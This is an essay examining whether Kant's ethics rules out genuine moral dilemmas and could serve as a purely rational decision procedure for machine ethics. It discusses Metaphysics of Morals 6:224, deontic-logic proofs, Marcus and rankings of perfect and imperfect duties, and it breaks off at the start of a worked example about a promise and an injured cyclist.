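# Whether Kantian ethics avoids moral dilemmas and works as a purely rational procedure

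## What is claimed for Kant's ethics, and the ideas needed to judge it

Kantian ethics is the moral theory that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set out chiefly in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Its supreme principle is the categorical imperative, a command that holds for every rational being, whatever that being wants. Kant looks first to the principle on which a person acts and whether everyone could act on it, whereas consequentialists judge an act by its results and virtue ethicists by the character behind it. He thought immoral conduct is always irrational because he took the categorical imperative to be a principle of rationality itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains.

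Readers often credit this theory with three features which, taken together, make it sound like something a programmer could write down and run:

- The no-conflict thesis: duties never truly conflict. Where two of them seem to, at most one really binds.
- The knowledge thesis: moral judgment is a kind of knowledge. "It is wrong to lie for a loan" is true, people can know it, and it does more than vent disapproval.
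- The reason-alone thesis: reason is enough to guide conduct, without help from feeling, custom or revelation.

None of these follows from the others. A code whose only command was "never lie" would be free of conflicts even if it expressed only a distaste for liars, because a person can nearly always stay silent. Conversely, someone could know that she has obligations to two people and that she cannot meet both.

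A programmer has good reason to hope that all three claims are true. Rules that never conflict can be programmed into a machine unchanged. Rules that do conflict may require and forbid the same act, and because any statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, one conflict can corrupt unrelated verdicts. If moral judgments are knowledge, a bad output is an error that someone can find and correct, not just a difference of taste between the machine and its owner. If reason alone is enough, a machine that can draw inferences has everything it needs, even if it has no feelings.

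These hopes recur in the literature on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into software. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) proposes that a simple consistency test on a person's principle could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011) suggests that rules suit computers because computers can process them. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, likes Kant's first formula because it names no particular acts, so the programmer need not list human moral intuitions in advance. According to *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), testing a principle takes less outside knowledge than assessing states of affairs or a person's character.

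However, Olson's system needs enough factual background before it can return a verdict. Olson also reports that philosophers remain divided over what Kant meant by a "contradiction", which the test is supposed to detect, whereas *Automated Kantian Ethics* treats the scholarly debates behind its choices as close to settled. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright starts from the observation that legal obligations do conflict. She reads Kant's philosophy of law as requiring enforceable laws to be consistent, and she wants software to expose the conflicts so that people can qualify the rules that produce them. On her reading, a programmer cannot assume that a given set of rules is already consistent.

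### Maxims, the imperative and two kinds of duty

A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. It usually has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E", as in "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, though I do not intend to, in order to get cash." Because the maxim includes the purpose, two people can do the same thing on different maxims. In Olson's example, one agent may reduce pollution out of duty and another for public relations. Software given only the outward act cannot tell the two maxims apart, so it cannot run a Kantian test until somebody supplies the purpose.

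An imperative is categorical if it binds a person regardless of her goals. Kant contrasts it with the hypothetical imperative, which binds her only because she has a particular goal. For example, someone who means to catch the ten o'clock train must leave the house by half past nine, but she no longer has to if she gives up the trip. A categorical imperative would require her to return a neighbour's money even if she would like to keep it.

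Kant states the categorical imperative in several formulas, and his readers mostly use two. The formula of universal law tells a person to act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will as a law for everyone. If everyone short of money made false promises like the borrower's, nobody would believe them, and her own promise would no longer get her the cash. The test is whether she can will her maxim and the universal law together without contradiction, not whether she would like to live in that world.

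Under the humanity formula, she must treat humanity, in herself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means roughly the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. The word "merely" leaves room for using other people as means in some ways. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is fine as long as she treats him in a way he could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. If she jumps out at the lights without paying, she treats him merely as a means.

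Kant derives particular duties from these formulas, and the duties differ in how much choice they leave. A narrow duty specifies what a person must or must not do. If she owes a friend fifty euros on Friday, she must pay the full amount that day. A wide duty requires her to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, but leaves her latitude about when, how and for whom she acts on it. She may spend her Saturdays at a food bank or drive an elderly neighbour to the doctor instead, but she may not make it her policy never to help anyone.

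Philosophers dispute how far this latitude goes. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends a generous reading, on which a person who has sincerely adopted the end of helping others may still pass up some chances to help for the sake of a private interest. Pauline Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann, whose work he criticises, hold that only another duty (or, Timmermann adds, sheer impossibility) can excuse her. Galvin's best evidence is a footnote in the *Groundwork* where Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination, which at least suggests that imperfect duties do allow some. The dispute matters for the no-conflict thesis because, on the strict reading, every opportunity to help carries a moral claim that only another moral claim can override, so duties compete often, and much more often than on Galvin's reading.

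Philosophers often use "perfect" to mean narrow and "imperfect" to mean wide. This is usually harmless, but the two distinctions do not always match. Kant counts the prohibition of suicide as a perfect duty to oneself, and it is narrow in content because it forbids a specific act. Yet the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties* notes that he discusses such duties in the Doctrine of Virtue, the half of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on ethical duties, where he says that ethical duties are of wide obligation. The prohibition's place in the system therefore implies that it should be wide.

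Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties causes trouble partly because it combines several contrasts. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) separates three: whether the opposite maxim is inconceivable as a universal law or merely impossible to will, whether morality ever permits a person to pass over the duty, and whether the duty admits of degrees. These contrasts need not coincide. *In Defense of (Kantian) Imperfect Duty* (Hope 2026) also warns against confusing Kant's criteria with the perfect/imperfect distinctions that other philosophers draw. Questions about conflict depend on how much room for choice a duty leaves, which the terms "narrow" and "wide" describe directly.

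### What counts as a moral dilemma

In philosophy, a moral dilemma is a situation in which every available option violates a binding duty, so a person does something wrong whatever she chooses. This is stricter than ordinary speech, where almost any difficult moral decision counts as a dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a dilemma when morality requires her to do each of two acts, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other.

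The last condition rules out many conflicts between duties. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. Returning what one has borrowed is normally a duty, but here the duty to protect people from harm overrides it. The man does no wrong by keeping the weapon for now, so he does not face a dilemma. The same can be true when the choice is painful. A woman who must testify truthfully against her brother may suffer over it for years, but her case is not a dilemma if the duty to tell the truth prevails.

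A person can also seem to face a moral dilemma when she doesn't know which of her duties is stronger. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in occupied France who was torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. Perhaps one of these duties was stronger and the student could not tell which. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) calls such cases epistemic dilemmas and distinguishes them from moral dilemmas, because a person may have to admit that whatever she does *may* be wrong, which is much weaker than saying that whatever she does *is* wrong.

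Some choices are between permitted options. A swimmer who can save either of two drowning people, but not both, does nothing wrong whichever she saves. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, extends this treatment to every conflict that has no solution. He argues that when neither consideration outweighs the other, the person's only actual obligation is to satisfy one or the other, which she can do.

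The test case is Sophie, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells her to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so ranking duties can't settle her choice. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist give an answer like Brink's, that she ought to save one child or the other. Many people find it callous to say that she then does nothing wrong, but that reaction alone is not an argument against the answer. If even one such case remains a dilemma after every attempt to resolve it, dilemmas exist, and a theory that leaves no room for them is mistaken about that case.

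Kant is among those who hold that moral dilemmas are impossible. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he denies that duties can conflict, though he grants that grounds of obligation (considerations that count toward a duty but may not be enough to create one) can. Even if he is right, this helps a programmer less than she might expect. A theory that never demands two incompatible things can still fail to guide action by giving no verdict, which philosophers call a gap. A program with no rules, for example, would never face a dilemma, but it would also never get a verdict.

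### Three meanings of "purely rational"

The claim that Kantian ethics is "purely rational" is ambiguous, because the phrase can describe where the moral law comes from, how a person reaches a verdict, or what moves her to act on it.

Kant is firmest about the origin of the moral law. He held that the basic principle of morality comes from reason and that philosophers must establish it a priori, without relying on observation. Observation could show what people do or what benefits them, but neither amounts to an unconditional "must". However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that many of the specific duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* appear to rest on general facts about human beings that Kant knew from experience.

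A separate question is whether reasoning alone takes a person from the moral law to a verdict on her case. For a programmer, the question is whether Kant supplies a decision procedure, a finite series of steps that takes a case as input and returns a verdict without further discretion. Onora O'Neill and John Rawls both read the formula of universal law as a summary of something like this. But Kant said in his lectures that moral laws "cannot, after all, have regard to every little circumstance", and he held that people need judgment, the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule.

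Kant thinks people are moved to act morally partly by a feeling he calls respect, which is akin to awe and which reason itself produces in someone who recognises the moral law. In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dieter Schönecker grants that a machine could probably run a universalization test. But he argues that it could not have practical reason, because for Kant reason brings about human action only through feelings, and computers have none.

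The borrower's false promise shows how different these questions are. According to Kant, her promise is wrong whatever she wants and whatever her neighbours think, and in that sense the law against it comes from reason. But to reach that verdict, someone has to state her maxim, decide which details of her plan belong in it, and know how lenders treat worthless promises. It is far from obvious that these steps involve only inference. Even after reaching the verdict, she may still lie, or tell the truth only because she fears getting caught.

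*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) models Kantianism as deducing duties "by pure reason", which conflates the source of the law with the method of applying it. A program that only has to flag the false promise still needs the method, though it can perhaps do without respect for the law.

The knowledge thesis does not supply that method either. The British philosopher W. D. Ross was a cognitivist who thought that moral judgments can be true, and that people can know they have duties to keep promises and to prevent harm. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend and passes an injured cyclist on the way. Ross would say that there is a fact about what the man ought to do. But he rejected any fixed ranking of the two duties, because which one outweighs the other depends on how serious the promise and the harm are. The man has to judge from the particulars,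 and he may get it wrong. Ross's theory therefore gives a programmer no series of steps to implement.

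## Why Kant says duties cannot collide

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant deals with conflicts of duty in a single paragraph. Scholars cite it as 6:224, after its volume and page in the standard German edition. It is the only explicit discussion of the subject that he published, according to Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, so the no-conflict thesis rests largely on a few lines. They run as follows:

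1. Duty and obligation express the "objective practical necessity" of certain actions.
2. Two opposite rules cannot both be objective and necessary at the same time.
3. So if a person has a duty to act on one rule, she has no duty to act on the opposite rule, and acting on it would even be "contrary to duty".
4. A collision of duties is therefore "entirely inconceivable".

"Objective" here means independent of what the person wants, and "practical" means that she must do the thing, not that she will.

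The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which is obvious for ordinary necessity. If a dropped stone must fall, it can't also be true that it must not fall, since the stone would then have to do both. But people can fail to do what they must. If a man must pay a debt and must also not pay it, nothing impossible has to happen, because he can still either pay or not pay, though he breaks a rule either way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the contradictory of "she ought to do A" is "it is not the case that she ought to do A". "She ought not to do A" is a different claim, and showing that the two oughts exclude each other requires a further principle.

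Kant gives no such principle in the paragraph, though he comes close to one elsewhere. Earlier in the same introduction, he contrasts human beings with a holy being, whose nature leads it to do what is right. And in the *Groundwork* he says that what a person ought to do is what she would do if reason governed her without hindrance. Step 2 looks more plausible if duty is understood this way. If A and B exclude each other, even a perfect will would do at most one of them, so at most one can be a duty. This reconstruction assumes that an action a perfect will would leave undone was never a duty, which defenders of dilemmas deny.

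Kant allows that grounds of obligation can conflict. Suppose a woman's father needs a lift to the hospital at three o'clock, and she could also help her neighbour move house at three. Both facts are grounds of obligation. But if her father's need is the stronger ground, then on Kant's account her only duty at three is to drive him. She has no duty to help her neighbour then, not even a weaker one that she could be excused for breaking, and she would act contrary to duty if she helped her neighbour instead.

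In one older English translation, Kant says that "neither the one nor the other" ground may be enough to obligate her, which would leave her with no duty at all. In the German, he says that one or the other is not enough, which fits his conclusion at the end of the sentence that one of the two is not a duty.

The losing ground is also real. Timmermann takes grounds to be the results of valid arguments that a person correctly judges to apply to her situation, though something else can defeat them. Kant does not explain in the paragraph how she can tell which ground is stronger.

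### What Kant was correcting

Kant ends the paragraph by correcting the formula that the stronger obligation wins (*fortior obligatio vincit*). In practical philosophy, he writes, the stronger ground of obligation wins (*fortior obligandi ratio vincit*). The correction is easiest to understand alongside the theories he grew up with and taught from. *Ein Konflikt in der Maxime* (2023) compares his view with three influential models of moral conflict, those of Christian Wolff, Alexander Baumgarten and the Jesuit casuists.

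Wolff, the dominant philosopher in Germany during Kant's youth, held that to obligate someone to an action is to connect a motive with it. People can have motives for two incompatible actions at once, so such obligations can easily conflict. Wolff wrote about collisions of laws, in which a person cannot satisfy two laws together and has to make an exception to one. Baumgarten, whose textbooks Kant used for his ethics lectures, tied obligation more narrowly to the motives that outweigh the rest, but he too thought of obligations as stronger or weaker. On both accounts, it makes sense to follow the stronger obligation when two conflict, because motives differ in strength.

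Kant had separated obligation from motives of this sort. He thinks of obligation as a kind of necessity, and an action can't be slightly necessary. So if anything in a moral conflict has degrees, it must be the grounds for the obligation and not the obligation itself. On the older formula, the woman had an obligation to the neighbour and a stronger one overrode it, whereas on Kant's formula she never owed him that hour.

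Jesuit casuists wrote about moral conflict for confessors, who had to advise people about particular cases. Much of their discussion concerned doubtful cases, in which respected theologians disagreed about whether a law bound a person in her circumstances. Many casuists accepted probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on an opinion with solid support even if the opposite opinion has more. Kant rejected probabilism in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he insists that a person must be certain her action is not wrong before she does it.

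He shares some of the casuists' concern with the individual case, though. He locates the clash of grounds in the maxim, which he describes as a rule that a person prescribes to herself. This probably explains the paper's German title, which means "A conflict in the maxim". *Ein Konflikt in der Maxime* places moral conflict on the border between theory and practice. Resolving it therefore takes both a consistent theory, which a sound proof that duties never collide would supply, and a person who judges her own case conscientiously.

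### Two proofs against dilemmas

Philosophers now often state the case against dilemmas in deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Write O(A) for "she ought to do A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two proofs, and both begin by supposing that somebody is in a dilemma:

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. She cannot do both A and B.

Nothing here is contradictory yet. An opponent of dilemmas has to add principles that turn it into a contradiction.

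One proof adds deontic consistency, the rule that if A is obligatory, not-A is not. It also needs a rule of inheritance: if doing one thing necessarily brings another with it, and the former is obligatory, so is the latter. The proof continues:

4. Necessarily, if she does B, she does not do A. (from 3)
5. O(not-A) (from 2 and 4, by inheritance)
6. It is not the case that O(not-A). (from 1, by deontic consistency)

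Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions is false. "Necessarily" refers to physical necessity. It is logically possible for Sophie to save both of her children, but the guard will not let her.

The other proof relies on ought implies can, the principle that nobody has an obligation to do what she cannot do. It combines this with agglomeration, the rule that an obligation to do A and an obligation to do B add up to an obligation to do both. From the same three starting lines it goes:

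4. O(A and B) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
5. If O(A and B), then she can do both. (by ought implies can)
6. It is not the case that O(A and B). (from 3 and 5)

Again the last line contradicts line 4.

Kant's paragraph closely matches the proof from deontic consistency. Suppose the woman has a duty to drive her father, and helping her neighbour would stop her from doing so. By inheritance, she has a duty not to help her neighbour, which is what Kant means when he says that acting on the opposite rule would be "contrary to duty". By deontic consistency, she therefore has no duty to help her neighbour, which is the other half of Kant's sentence. Kant does not mention what an agent is able to do or combine separate duties into one, so refuting "ought implies can" or agglomeration would not refute his argument at 6:224.

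This matters because most of the debate has been about the other proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, since deontic consistency and inheritance have the better claim to be conceptual truths, and suggests that the influence of Bernard Williams may explain it. In his 1965 article "Ethical Consistency", Williams defended moral conflict by giving up agglomeration. His move is plausible because a graduate, for example, may have good reason to accept each of two job offers but no reason to accept both. Kant can reply that the offers supply grounds, and that grounds do not simply add up but actual duties do.

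Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's picture of conflict but thinks Williams rejected too much. If two obligations never combine, a person who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door can't conclude that she ought to do both, even when she easily could. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can", so that, roughly, obligations combine only when she can meet them together.

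Other defenders of dilemmas, such as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, kept agglomeration and took dilemmas to be counterexamples to the principle that ought implies can. But neither side can settle the dispute if its only evidence is the claim the other side rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a standoff and asks defenders of dilemmas for independent reasons to reject the principle.

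To count against Kant, those reasons would have to be reasons to reject deontic consistency or inheritance. Deontic consistency is hard to give up because it follows from two rules that look like definitions: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible just when it is not forbidden. Even Lemmon thought that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

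Inheritance is easier to challenge. The usual objection is the Good Samaritan paradox. A nurse ought to bandage a man's stab wound. She can't do that unless somebody has stabbed him, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that somebody stabbed him. That conclusion is absurd, but the paradox does not help the defender of dilemmas much, because an opponent can restrict the rule to things that are still up to the same person, which is all the proof needs.

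A better objection comes from the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus (1921–2012). She held that obligations depend on how one describes an action, so a duty to do A is not automatically a duty to do everything A involves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* reports. Driving to the hospital burns petrol, but it would be strange to say the woman has a duty to burn petrol. Similarly, a defender can say that Sophie has a duty to save her son and a duty to save her daughter, but no duty *not to save* either of them. Line 5 of the proof then does not follow. Kant would have to reply that whatever makes a duty impossible to fulfil is itself contrary to duty. That seems right for the woman who goes off to carry boxes, but much less obviously right for Sophie.

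### What Kant means by "ought implies can"

Philosophers most often invoke the principle that "ought implies can" here, although 6:224 does not depend on it. Hay observes in *Kant on Moral Dilemmas* (2022) that the principle, as standardly attributed to Kant, would leave no room for dilemmas in Kantian ethics. How much it excludes depends on what Kant meant by it.

Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, distinguishes a strong version of the principle that ‘ought’ implies ‘can’ from a weak one. The strong version implies that no act can be right if human beings are incapable of it, while the weak one implies only that they have no obligation to do it. James Griffin uses the strong version against utilitarianism. He argues that its demand for impartiality is not a moral norm, because human beings are too attached to their families and projects to be impartial.

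Stern thinks only the weak principle has a good argument behind it. It is wrong to blame people for what they can't control, but that excuses the person without showing that what she did was right.

Stern then goes through the passages in which Kant seems to endorse the principle and finds only the weak version. When Kant writes in the *Religion* that "duty commands nothing but what we can do", he is discussing how the moral law addresses human beings, as a command they must obey, and not limiting the law to fit their abilities. He usually reasons from duty to ability. A man who faces death unless he gives false testimony may not know whether he would refuse, but he judges that he *can*, because he is aware that he ought to. Stern borrows Timmermann's phrase for this, "you can because you ought". Kant also says explicitly that philosophers must not derive ethical duties from people's observed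 capacity to fulfil them.

The weaker reading leaves very little room for dilemmas, because the proof with agglomeration is about obligations, and on Stern's reading Kant still accepts that nobody has an obligation to do what she can't. The reading does allow that saving the second child can still be right in some sense, and worthy of admiration if anyone could manage it, without Sophie having a duty to do it on top of saving the first.

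Restricting the meaning of "can" would make more difference. According to *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, Christine Korsgaard takes Kant to be concerned only with psychological ability. If she were right, the principle would not rule out a duty for Sophie to save both children, since nothing in her mind prevents her from doing so. But the paper treats Korsgaard's reading as a mistake. It also counts Stern among those who misread Kant on the subject, though one of the passages Stern collects supports the paper against Korsgaard. In his essay on theory and practice, Kant says that nobody could have a duty to aim at an effect that was not also "possible in experience". The guard makes saving both children impossible in experience, however strong Sophie's will is.

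### Whether Kant denies only that duties cancel

Allen Wood and Hay read 6:224 more narrowly. Kant first defines a collision as a relation in which one duty "would annul the other, in whole or in part", then argues that collisions are inconceivable. On their reading, he denies only that duties cancel each other. Two duties may both stay in force even when a person cannot fulfil both, and that would be a dilemma. It is a point in favour of this reading that it follows Kant's definition closely. It would also explain why Kant objects to saying that a stronger obligation defeats a weaker one.

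In the next sentence, Kant writes that if a person has a duty to act on one rule, then acting on the opposite rule is "not only no duty" but "contrary to duty". Wood and Hay can accept the second phrase, since anyone who believes in dilemmas agrees that each option is contrary to a duty. But "no duty" contradicts their view if the sentence covers the cases they have in mind, because in a dilemma the person also has a duty to do the other thing.

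So they need to argue that the sentence does not cover those cases, and they can appeal to the word "opposite". "Keep your promises" and "break your promises" are opposite rules, whereas people can usually follow both "help your parents" and "help your neighbours". Those two conflict only when circumstances prevent someone from doing both, such as when a parent has a hospital appointment at the time a neighbour needs help. Perhaps Kant means only that morality can't contain opposite rules.

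That would make Kant's conclusion true but trivial. It also fits poorly with what follows, because he turns directly to grounds that conflict in a particular person and again says that one of them is not a duty. But he describes only a conflict in which one ground isn't sufficient to obligate, and doesn't consider a person who has two sufficient grounds for incompatible acts. Wood and Hay could still claim that such a person has two duties. If step 3 applies to her, however, she can't have both, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how Kant could conclude that collisions of duty are inconceivable.

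Timmermann therefore seems right that the text leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Hay also argues that Kantians *should* accept dilemmas, whatever Kant thought, and that proposal does not depend on this paragraph.

### Marcus on consistent rules

Many philosophers have assumed that a moral code that can produce dilemmas must be inconsistent and need repair. Marcus attacked this assumption in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together. Marcus proposed that a set of rules is likewise consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

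Marcus illustrates this with a deliberately silly card game. Two players split a shuffled deck and turn up their top cards in pairs. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards whatever their colour. If the players turn up a black king and a red four, the king wins by both rules. If they turn up a red ace and a black two, the ace wins by one rule and the two wins by the other, so the players are stuck. But the deck could be ordered so that whenever a black card meets a red one, the black card is at least as high, and the players would then finish the game without noticing a problem. The rules are therefore consistent by Marcus's definition, although a shuffled deck will almost certainly produce a clash.

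Marcus thinks moral rules can clash without contradicting each other. A lucky person might go through life obeying both "keep your promises" and "prevent harm." When the two do clash, she blames the circumstances, not the rules or the person's will: "The circumstances of the world conspire against us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Reducing the code to a single rule wouldn't help, because someone can owe the same thing to two people and have only enough for one.

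This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a dilemma that the code is inconsistent, but it is less clearly a reply to Kant. At 6:224 he asks whether two opposed duties can bind one person at one time, and showing that all the rules could be obeyed in some other world does not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. In a world of honest clients she could do both, but knowing this does not help her when her own client has just lied on the stand. Kant, Mill and Ross may well have understood that a code can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent and still have wanted a theory that settles what to do in such cases.

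Marcus's second argument does engage with Kant. In Plato's example, a man refuses to return a weapon to its dangerous owner. He could have kept his promise to return it, but he chose to prevent harm instead, and Marcus does not see why choosing one duty should make the other disappear. If he ought to have kept the promise, and could have, then he has left a duty unmet, even though he could not have met both. On this view, a perfect will can leave duties undone, which the reconstruction of Kant's step 2 rules out.

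The argument shows that applying "ought implies can" to each duty separately doesn't remove either of them. But it gives no independent reason to think that both were duties, and Kant would say that the promise was only a ground of obligation. In a 1996 paper Marcus went further and rejected deontic consistency itself, arguing that it doesn't fit the facts of moral dilemmas. She joked that such systems of logic had been "devised as they were for a kingdom of ends", Kant's name for an ideal community of rational beings who make moral law together. As an objection to Kant, this also assumes that dilemmas exist. The point about descriptions, that a duty to save one child is not a duty to abandon the other, seems to me stronger because it doesn't make that assumption.

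Her practical advice is easier to accept. If clashes come from circumstances, people can often change those circumstances, and Marcus held that they ought "to arrange our lives and institutions so as to minimize or avoid dilemmas". A person can check her diary before she promises Saturday evening to a second friend. A law firm can refuse to represent both sides of a lawsuit. Marcus later came to think that this principle was burdensome and asked for more than duty requires, since the surest way to avoid conflicts is to take on few commitments, and a full life has many. Kant could accept the advice without believing in dilemmas, because breaking the promise lets the second friend down even if she has only a ground of obligation on her side.

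## How competing grounds of obligation are ranked

If duties never conflict, then any conflict must be between grounds of obligation, and Kant says very little about what a ground is. Elke Elisabeth Schmidt reports in her chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume that his interpreters disagree. Some take a ground to be a bare fact. Others take it to be a provisional duty, which holds unless something defeats it, and others combine the two ideas.

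In the case of the woman whose father needs a lift to the hospital, the ground on the bare-fact reading is that he has an appointment and can't get there alone. But it is also a fact that it is raining, and this reading doesn't explain why his appointment counts toward a duty and the rain doesn't. On the provisional reading, the appointment counts because it already gives her a provisional duty to drive him. But provisional duties often conflict, so Kant's distinction between grounds and duties starts to look like a difference in terminology.

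Timmermann avoids both problems by treating grounds as valid arguments that can be defeated. The woman has a valid argument for driving her father, which combines the principle that she should help people in need with the fact that he has an appointment. The argument can still fail to produce an obligation if she lacks the means to drive him, whether for physical, psychological or moral reasons. Her car may not start, for example, or the only working car may belong to a neighbour who has refused to lend it.

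Timmermann also thinks that grounds conflict only among ethical duties, such as gratitude, which for Kant are duties that nobody may force a person to fulfil. A creditor may enforce a debt, so the debt does not have to compete with the debtor's other concerns. But Richard McCarty, in a 1991 paper, holds that enforceable duties can supply competing grounds too.

### A rule without a measure

Applying Kant's rule that the stronger ground prevails requires knowing what makes one ground stronger than another, but Kant gives neither a scale nor a list. Timmermann concedes that it is difficult to say in theory where a ground's strength comes from.

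Elsewhere Kant ranks obligations more crudely, in passages collected in Salam's (2014) *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*. In student notes from his ethics lectures, Kant says that imperfect duties "always succumb to perfect ones". He imagines that a friend who once did him a kindness is in distress, but the money he could give her is set aside for a debt he owes to a rich creditor, who wouldn't suffer by waiting. Kant says he must still pay the debt first because it "binds absolutely". He also says that a witness must tell the truth even if it harms his father. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he contrasts what other people's needs require with what their rights require, and says that need supplies only a ground of obligation.

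This ranks grounds by category without measuring them. Similarly, a traffic rule that ambulances go before cars settles many cases but does not help when two cars meet.

Mark White holds that imperfect duties can sometimes trump perfect ones because they can have stronger grounds, and he cites the paragraph at 6:224 in support. Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016) replies that the texts give no basis for this view. The paragraph mentions neither perfect nor imperfect duties, so it is compatible with White's view but hardly supports it, and the lecture notes count against his view.

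White's best evidence is probably a set of questions that Kant leaves open in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant asks whether the Roman hero Curtius murdered himself when he leapt to certain death to save his country, and whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself before his madness could make him harm others. If the prohibition of suicide always outranked concern for other people, these questions would have easy answers. Salam thinks Kant's explicit statements outweigh them. That seems right about what Kant believed, although the clearest of those statements come from his students' notes, while the open questions are in a book he published.

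Salam counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties, rejects nine as untenable, and argues that none of the twelve justifies giving perfect duties priority. One defence of this priority, from an earlier paper by Timmermann, appeals to the universal-law test. A maxim that violates a perfect duty fails the test twice, because nobody can conceive of it as a universal law and so nobody can will it as one, while a maxim that violates an imperfect duty can be conceived as a universal law and fails only because nobody can will it. Salam replies that failing twice makes a maxim no more impermissible than failing once.

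The ranking also has consequences that are hard to accept. Salam describes someone who can either repay a penny to a rich lender or give a million pounds to the poor, but can't do both. If perfect duties always take precedence over imperfect ones, she must repay the penny.

### Narrow and wide duties in pairs

The missing measure would matter less if people could always satisfy all their duties together. Schmidt argues that they can, by going through the possible pairings:

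- **Narrow with narrow.** Narrow duties are negative, so they only tell people to leave things undone. A person can refrain from murder and from theft at the same time. She can even do it in her sleep.
- **Wide with wide.** Wide duties prescribe maxims and not particular acts. A woman with one free evening can help a stranger now and repay an old kindness next week.
- **Narrow with wide.** The wide duty lets her act on another occasion, and the narrow duty only tells her what not to do on this one.

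The first pairing is flawed because many narrow duties are not negative. If a woman owes a friend fifty euros on Friday, she has to act to pay the debt. Schmidt acknowledges a similar exception in Kant's legal philosophy, a duty to enter into a society in which each person can keep what is his.

McCarty's counterexamples use positive duties of this kind. According to Schmidt, McCarty sets the duty to keep promises, or to obey the civil authorities, against the duty not to lie. For example, a clerk's superior may order him to sign a false statement, or a man may have promised a colleague that he would falsely tell their boss she is at the dentist. A defender of Kant can reply that nobody can acquire a duty to do wrong, so the order has no authority and the promise was never binding.

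*Promises and Conflicting Obligations* rejects this reply. It argues that a binding promise can conflict with other promises and with obligations that do not come from promises, and that neither of two main approaches to promising, as a matter of natural right or as a social practice, can explain why such conflicts should not occur. Even if the reply works for promises to lie, it doesn't resolve a conflict between two innocent promises. Suppose a man has promised to look after his sister's children on Saturday and to drive his neighbour to the maternity ward whenever her labour starts, and it starts on Saturday. Salam finds it unclear whether promises can conflict like this without some fault in the person who made them, and the man probably should have warned his sister. But ranking narrow duties above wide ones can't tell him what to do now, because both of his duties are narrow.

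McCarty claims only that the grounds of perfect duties can conflict. Kant could agree and still deny that the duties themselves can, but he would then need a way to tell which of two such grounds is stronger.

Conflicts between a narrow and a wide duty seem easier to avoid. Daniel Statman compares them to the commands of two masters, one who says "Do A" and another who says "Do any of these things". The servant can obey both. Salam answers that this works only if at least one of those things is compatible with A. In one of his examples, a company owner tells ten employees to count the day's sales independently, and a manager has to report the results. After several of them get the same figure, the manager would like to let the rest off and say that all ten counted. She can be both honest and helpful if there is some other way to help them. But if she can help only by lying, the latitude of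 the wide duty no longer gives her a reason to be honest, and she needs to know how much each duty matters.

Schmidt responds that a wide duty remains wide even when a single act would fulfil it today, since other acts will fulfil it on other days. A passer-by must save a drowning child because there is no reason not to. But Schmidt thinks Kant would not allow even a minor crime, such as stealing something from a supermarket, to save a child's life. The latitude of wide duties can't explain that verdict, because the passer-by can't save this child on another day. The verdict depends on ranking the narrow duty above the wide one, a priority that Salam finds unsupported.

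The argument from latitude works best for two wide duties, as long as the person has enough free time. As Salam notes, someone who spends almost all her time at the office may never fulfil both. Perhaps wide duties require less of people with less time. But if two people need urgent help at once, putting one of them off means not helping that person at all.

Checking duties in pairs also misses some conflicts. Salam points out that three duties can be impossible to fulfil together even when any two of them are compatible. For example, a woman who has promised an hour to each of three friends and has only two hours left can keep any two of her promises, but not all three.

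### A promise and an injured cyclist

The following case shows how much depends on the choice of reading. A man has promised to be at a garage at six to look over a used car that his friend wants to buy. At ten to six he finds a cyclist by the road with a broken leg. Nobody else is around, his phone is dead, and getting her to a doctor will take an hour.

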